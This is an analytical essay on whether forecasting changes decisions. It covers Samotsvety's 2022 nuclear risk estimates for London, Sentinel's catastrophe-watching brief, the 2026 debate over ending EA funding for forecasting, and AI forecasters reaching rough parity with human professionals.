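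By October 2022, the group gave Russia a 16% chance of using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. It put the chance of a strike on London over the next one to three months at about 0.02%, up from 0.012% for the month covered by its March forecast. It also advised readers to leave major cities if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine, since that would raise the risk about tenfold. This advice is probably the most useful part of either forecast, because readers can follow it without settling the disputed numbers.

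The numbers were shaky. The forecasters' direct estimates of the chance of a strike on London in October combined to 0.066%, more than three times what their own step-by-step estimates implied. A reader of Nuño Sempere's forum version found that four of the seven forecasters had failed at least two of three consistency tests. The reader thought the aggregation was mainly filtering out answers that people had not considered carefully. Sempere replied that some of this came from working quickly. He had also corrected an error in the aggregation a day after publication, and two weeks later he called the estimates dated.

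A former senior US official had earlier told Sempere there was a 20% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by the end of the year. Sempere thought this too high at the time, but by October he considered it reasonable and wished he had deferred more. Russia used none that year, which is consistent with a 20% forecast.

### What readers did with it

Samotsvety's *Media mentions* lists coverage of the group's forecasts in *Wired*, *El País*, Vox and CNN. CNN reported that the group gave a 0.8% chance of a Russian nuclear attack on London. The 0.8% was the annual rate for a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO that killed at least one person anywhere, so CNN's figure for London was several times too high. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, told Vox that he admired the group and wished that institutions like his would score their own forecasts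 in the same way.

There is much less evidence that the forecasts changed decisions. One reader of the March forecast knew people already acting on their own conclusions. Another had spent the week buying supplies and working out when to move to the countryside, and expected the forecast to be useful. A New Yorker deciding whether to leave found it "really helpful" but did not report a decision. In October, a commenter wrote that the update would save 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, a lot of time. If it happened, that was a real benefit, but it made it easier to produce an estimate, not to decide what to do about it. The forecast did lead to one payment, after a reader recommended retroactive funding for it through the Future Fund.

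None of these people said that they had stayed or left because of Samotsvety. This is weak evidence of failure, because others rarely notice when someone takes advice to stay put. Suppose a worried Londoner was about to go away for a month and lose 40 working hours, but read the forecast and stayed. On Samotsvety's figures, that reader gained a net 30 hours. A reader who was going to stay anyway gained only some peace of mind.

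### Sentinel

Sempere founded Sentinel with Rai Sur, a former crypto entrepreneur who posts on the EA Forum as rai. In their 2024 funding memo, Sempere and Sur proposed watching for catastrophes as they develop, arguing that forecasters do best when predicting months ahead and that large institutions often react slowly.

Sentinel collects millions of news items a week and uses language models to pick out those that might matter. A small team of forecasters then discusses them and puts probabilities on what could follow. Sentinel also monitors Twitter and Reddit, using a cheap model to filter posts and a more expensive one to check those that remain. In November 2025, the team had five part-time forecasters, who cost about $85,000 a year and worked for less than the market rate.

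The main product is a free weekly brief. In an April 2026 issue, *US seizes Iranian cargo ship, Iran-US peace talks uncertain, cyberattack estimates*, Sempere (2026) reported a 14% chance that a cyberattack would do more than $15 billion of damage within a year, with individual forecasters between 5% and 25%. The same issue gave the Democrats a 41% chance of winning the US Senate. An insurer could perhaps use the cyberattack figure, but the Senate figure would probably have scored poorly for decision relevance on the scale that Sempere applied to Metaculus in 2021.

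In *Sentinel*, rai and Sempere (2025) reported that the brief had 3,936 subscribers by November 2025, up from 552 a year earlier, and that its readers included staff of AI companies and the US government. They gave Sentinel's Brier score as 0.1777, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but acknowledged that the score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. The forecasters also correctly anticipated that the World Health Organization would declare mpox an international emergency in 2024, but there is no record that anyone prepared earlier because of this.

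Sentinel's founders had intended to provide the preparation themselves. According to Sentinel's 2024 website, the forecasters would alert an emergency response team first and the public second. The team would then do whatever the crisis required, such as warning people with the power to act, building websites or gathering data. It was modelled on VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that phoned pharmacies during the COVID-19 pandemic to find out where Californians could get vaccinated, and did so faster than the state. Some early sceptics thought Sentinel should stick to forecasting and leave the response to others. The founders conceded that the response side was unproven but wanted to test it, because a team working alongside the forecasters could start sooner.

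By August 2024, the response team had ten members, including the two founders and one who acted more as an adviser. Sentinel put less emphasis on emergency response in 2025 because it lacked money, and there is no record of the team ever responding to an emergency. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* describes a tool for rehearsing disasters, built partly to improve Sentinel's response. In November 2025, rai and Sempere called the old reserve team "unnecessarily limiting" and proposed replacing it with an alert system that volunteers could sign up for themselves. They had not funded any of their plans, and asked for $130,000 for the alert system, $150,000 a year for a head of emergency response, $100,000 for an emergency fund and $45,000 for three drills.

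The published sums for Sentinel's finances differ, mostly because they measure different things at different times.

| Date | Sum | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $10,000 | First grant, through the funding platform Manifund |
| July 2024 | $85,000 | From a private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| November 2024 | About $350,000 | The amount the founders were trying to raise |
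| November 2025 | About $700,000 | Money in hand, towards a budget of about $1.6 million |
| December 2025 | $500,000 | The amount Sempere said Sentinel had raised |

The last two accounts are compatible if Sentinel already had about $200,000 when the new money came in, though neither explains the difference. In November 2025 Sentinel was spending about $300,000 a year, so $700,000 would have lasted a little over two years without expansion. It was still publishing in April 2026.

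Sempere and rai estimated that with the full $1.6 million, Sentinel would reduce existential risk by 3.5 basis points (0.035 percentage points), with a range from 0.4 to 11 basis points. They said they might be too optimistic about their own project, and that much of the impact depends on how people use the forecasts once Sentinel detects a catastrophe, which they had neither funded nor tried.

### The Cassandra problem

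In the December 2025 issue of his newsletter, *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (2025), Sempere wrote that a correct prediction does no good unless it sits in a context where somebody uses it. He called this the "Cassandra problem", after the woman in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. He also wrote that over the previous few years he had come to value distribution and decision support as well as forecasts.

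Scoblic had told Samotsvety something similar in 2022. He quoted a participant in a working group on forecasting who said that "well-calibrated forecasts are just table stakes", meaning that forecasters need good calibration but that it isn't enough. Sempere was already aware of the problem in 2021, having just judged that most Metaculus questions did not directly influence decisions. But in the pathways post he presented influencing decisions as just one of the ways forecasts do good. By 2025, he was treating the step from forecast to decision as work that somebody has to do.

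There is no record that the 2021 post shaped either group. Samotsvety's founders were competing together a year before Sempere wrote it. Sentinel's funding memo credits VaccinateCA and other private relief efforts, and quotes an essay by Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit on emergency response teams. Sentinel's original plan does match the post's pathway from forecasts to decisions, though, unusually, the forecasters would have had their own people to act on a warning.

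Distribution has received more effort than decision support so far. Sempere said he responded to the Cassandra problem by posting more on Twitter, and he also wanted to find users for promising forecasting tools through his newsletter, which has a few thousand readers. Distribution helps when the right person hasn't seen a forecast. Decision support has to start with a choice somebody faces and work out which probability would change it, as Samotsvety did for Londoners in 2022.

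## The 2026 dispute over whether funders and organisations use forecasts

Well before Sempere named the Cassandra problem, his Samotsvety teammate Eli Lifland was asking what stops forecasts from influencing decisions. In an essay on crowd forecasting, by which he mostly meant platforms such as Metaculus, Lifland wrote that it seemed likely to help with important decisions but that he had seen few cases where it did. For it to help, he wrote, someone first has to write a question whose answer bears on an important decision, then the forecasts have to be accurate and trustworthy enough, and decision-makers have to be willing to use them.

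Lifland doubted that unwillingness to use forecasts was the main obstacle within EA, because he had seen organisations ask for forecasts and not get useful ones. For example, a researcher at Rethink Priorities put questions about animal welfare on Metaculus to inform the organisation's work. Between 25 and 45 people answered each one, but the researcher seemed to have written most of the comments. Lifland suspected that most of the others had skimmed the question and nudged the existing forecast. He would not have given the results much weight in an important decision.

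Lifland attributed this to incentives, including his own. Metaculus's leaderboard rewarded spending a little time on each of many questions, and he spent several months forecasting every question due to resolve within a year and a half to climb it. He also noticed that when he explained his reasoning, other people moved their forecasts towards his, which gave him an incentive to keep it to himself. Decision makers then get a probability without the reasoning that might make it believable.

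Companies should be an easier case, since the people who ask the questions can also act on the answers. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) advised Upstart, an AI lending company, on whether to run a market where employees bet on future events. They considered a market worthwhile only if it was cheap to run, attracted enough traders to be accurate, did not damage morale too much, and gave decision makers answers worth more than the cost of writing and forecasting the questions. Businesses have been slow to adopt these markets, even though accuracy seems to have been achievable. Economists who studied markets at Google, Ford and a large materials company found that they beat the firms' own experts, with mean squared errors up to 25% lower.

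### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. The fund had paid for platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments, and projects promoting forecasts in high-stakes decisions. Key forecasting grants continue through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

A few months earlier, in the December 2025 issue of his Forecasting newsletter, Sempere had complained that applicants for philanthropic funding could wait several months for a grant, that grantmakers had little time for them, and that no grantmaker had really published a strategy. He contrasted this with Polymarket and Kalshi, two large prediction market companies, where developers could win or lose a competition every week. He considered offering promising public-interest projects about $10,000 a year each, paid within a week. That would be faster, but a developer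 would learn from such a grant only that a funder likes the project, not whether anybody will use the forecasts.

In the April issue of his newsletter, *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, published after the closure, Sempere (2026) kept his remarks on the programme for paying subscribers. He said he felt a bit freer to speak because a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed. In the free part, he argued that prediction markets struggle to connect to real decisions and are therefore under pressure to become casinos. He thought stocks avoid this problem because they reward people for backing a venture that succeeds. This is true of someone who puts money into a friend's new company, since the investment is itself a decision that helps the company. It is less true of someone who buys a listed share from another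 investor, because the company receives no new money.

### The case for stopping

The sharpest criticism that spring came from Marcus (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. Marcus had been the top forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket. By his count, EA funders had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, but he knew of very little forecasting that had led to demonstrably better decisions. In other areas, he could cite concrete results, such as hens moved out of cages and about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation.

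Marcus compared forecasting to cryptocurrency, saying that enthusiasts of both go looking for problems to solve with their tool. He granted that funding forecasting might once have made sense as a long shot, but said that a funder who backs long shots has to drop the ones that fail. He thought the funding had continued for cultural reasons, because forecasting is a game that appeals to people in EA, and moving a market from 57% to 53% feels like improving the world's knowledge. He also argued that if forecasts were really useful, funders would mostly pay forecasters to answer important questions, whereas they had mostly paid for platforms and tools.

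Marcus's accounting was rough. He included the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, among the organisations that had received millions. Someone from the centre replied that it had not and that it earned most of its income from clients who wanted forecasts for their decisions. Marcus conceded the point and said he had added up totals from the funder's spreadsheets. The error is small compared with $100 million, but it matters to the argument because paying clients are some evidence of demand for forecasts. Another commenter put the Forecasting Fund's grants at $15.9 million in 2025 alone, so a total in the high tens of millions is believable.

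The centre's representative agreed that too much money had gone to platforms and research, and said that nobody had ever funded the application of forecasts. The centre's forecasters were advising a British minister's team and had worked with leading AI companies. One of its forecasters, writing separately, thought Metaculus had used a lot of money without clearly changing much, and would have preferred smaller and stranger projects. This is similar to Sempere's complaint about grantmakers.

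### Evidence of use

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs studies of expert and crowd forecasts, gave the most examples in reply. He wrote that FRI had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards they need as their models become more capable, and had advised senior American national security officials. He could share few details, and later explained that FRI had mostly shown its case studies to its funders, who could assess their value.

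One of his examples is partly public. Forecasters in an FRI tournament on risks to humanity's survival expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also suggested that progress on those benchmarks would not settle disagreements about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving later asked researchers to propose better benchmarks. According to the chief executive, FRI was told that the tournament had played a role in this, and the funder's public write-up cites it. This is about the closest the dispute comes to an example of a funder changing its spending because of forecasts. It is unclear whether the funder would have made the same request anyway, and whether the resulting benchmarks were worth the money.

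One critic argued that FRI's influence might have made the companies' safety policies worse, because the superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) in its tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI absurdly low, in the critic's view. The chief executive answered that FRI's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That narrows the objection, though agreement between the two groups doesn't show that either is right.

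He also wanted a different comparison from Marcus's, because he thought FRI resembled a think tank or a provider of public data more than a charity that hands out bednets. Its benefits would therefore be diffuse and hard to measure. His view is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to measure too. He admitted that the impact so far had fallen well short of his hopes, and he supported more intensive comparisons with similar research.

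Other replies gave more ordinary examples of forecasts being used. One commenter said research into how hard it is to grow meat from cells had plausibly improved how millions of dollars were allocated, because funders had good alternatives such as campaigns against cages. In this case, a pessimistic forecast could change a grant in the way Sempere proposed in 2021. Another commenter doubted that the research had moved people in the right direction.

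A social scientist described using forecasts to decide how many people to recruit for an experiment. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the expected effect, so halving the expected effect means recruiting four times as many people. A forecast can therefore prevent a study that is too small to detect the effect. When Marcus suggested just asking three smart people, she replied that this is itself forecasting and that research can improve it. In her team's work, averaging people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remainder by about 60% again, leaving about 16% of the original error.

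### Different breaks in the same chain

A staff member at Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation that has made many forecasting grants, thought people were arguing about several kinds of spending at once. Some grants pay for better calibration, some for diffusion (such as new platforms), some for building capacity inside influential institutions, and some for public goods, meaning forecasts that many people can use. The staff member sympathised with Marcus but thought it was too early to call the whole effort a failure. They were most sceptical of paying for further precision, because they thought no important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%.

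The earlier grant example supports this. The funder needs a probability above two thirds, so it refuses the grant at either figure. A small correction is worth little even when it crosses the threshold. If the funder makes the $100,000 grant believing the probability is 68% when it is actually 65%, it loses only $2,500 in expectation. Precision matters more for rare catastrophes, where estimates can differ by a factor of 15, as Samotsvety's and Scoblic's did for London.

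The staff member had also investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed thought the useful part was writing clear questions and bringing disagreements into the open, and saw good forecasts as a side effect. Sempere had expected a similar benefit from drawing his diagrams in 2021. But while a funder can score forecasts, it would struggle to tell whether a think tank was reasoning better or merely enjoying the exercise.

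The founder of Inkling Markets and Cultivate Labs, two companies that run forecasting for organisations, had watched the field for 20 years, and his companies had worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. He wrote that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the forecasts, and that none had ever cancelled because the forecasts were too inaccurate. By his account, leaders didn't use even strikingly accurate forecasts about product launches and budgets, because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

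He has an interest in this account because it means his product wasn't to blame, and clients don't always tell a supplier why they leave. But the two causes he names are unflattering to a company that sells participation and advice. He also defended the expensive attempts to reach the American government, where a forecasting team may need former senior officials to get a meeting and then months to get a contract.

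He and Lifland, who found willing users and poor forecasts, were probably describing different customers, which would explain why their experiences seem to conflict. Rethink Priorities wanted answers about animal welfare and could not get enough careful work from volunteers. A large company can get good forecasts about its own products, but its managers may not use them if doing so could hurt their careers. Marcus looked only for improved decisions, the last step, so he would have found none if any earlier step had failed.

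The difference matters for where money should go. Suppose 30% of questions bear on a decision, 80% of forecasts are good enough, and decision makers heed 10% of them. If these are independent, the share of forecasts that does any good is

0.30 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 2.4%.

Perfect accuracy would raise this only to 3%, while getting decision makers to heed 30% of forecasts would raise it to 7.2%. These invented figures illustrate how Marcus could be right about most past grants while the founder is right that grants for a different purpose might work. The founder wanted funders to study the few organisations that do use forecasts, and to test arrangements where leaders agree in advance how a forecast will change a decision. A reader of Sempere's 2021 post had suggested something similar for drug approvals, and the founder's arrangements carry the same risk of gaming.

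The chief executive replied that he had been underwhelmed by both experts and superforecasters on AI progress, which they often underestimated. This complicates the founder's view that accuracy is no longer the problem. Accuracy may still be a problem in forecasts about AI, the subject that now receives much of the forecasting money.

### Cheap forecasts from AI

AI has changed the supply of forecasts faster than most people in the dispute expected. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters on Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

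In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the benchmark compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound, and the institute had listed the same weakness among its caveats. The objection doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, where people and machines forecast the same recent questions.

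The price of a forecast has fallen even further than the accuracy gap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, and put the chance at 7%. A second AI system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. In the earlier grant example, a forecast was worth about $6,700 to a funder considering a $100,000 grant. For a $1,000 grant with the same odds, it would be worth about $67, which is still well above $8.

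Besides increasing the number of forecasts, cheap forecasting removes one of the two reasons the founder's clients cancelled, because an organisation no longer needs to persuade employees to take part. Rethink Priorities would no longer depend on volunteers skimming its questions. Decision makers can also ask exactly what they need to know. In the invented example above, raising the share of relevant questions from 30% to 90% would help as much as tripling the share that people heed. But an organisation that buys its answers this way may miss the arguments over wording and evidence that the think tank's people valued most.

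The other reason for cancelling remains, and Alexander saw it in himself. He asked two AI systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. His own movement had recently put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably not one AI forecasters are good at. He noticed that he had just been criticising other people for the same stubbornness.

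He may still have been right to carry on. A 1% chance of the treaty justifies the effort if the treaty would be worth more than a hundred times the effort and the whole 1% is due to that effort. His movement needs to know how much its own work raises the probability, and a plain forecast of the treaty doesn't measure that.

A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens, also cannot show whether a grant makes a difference. Suppose strong projects succeed 80% of the time and weak ones 20%, with or without a grant, and a fund supports only the strong ones. Correct conditional forecasts would be 80% for funded projects and 20% for the rest, although the grants make no difference. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* offers a way around this for uses such as grantmaking. The company narrows the problem to a single decision-maker who has given the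 AI the full context and will soon make a choice that is hard to reverse.

It is still unclear how well such methods work. Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier FRI had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. FRI is now testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see its effects. Funders cannot do this with a grant.

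Alexander thought politicians would be hard to convince but people in EA would readily use AI forecasts in grantmaking on AI safety. That field is unusually hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did.
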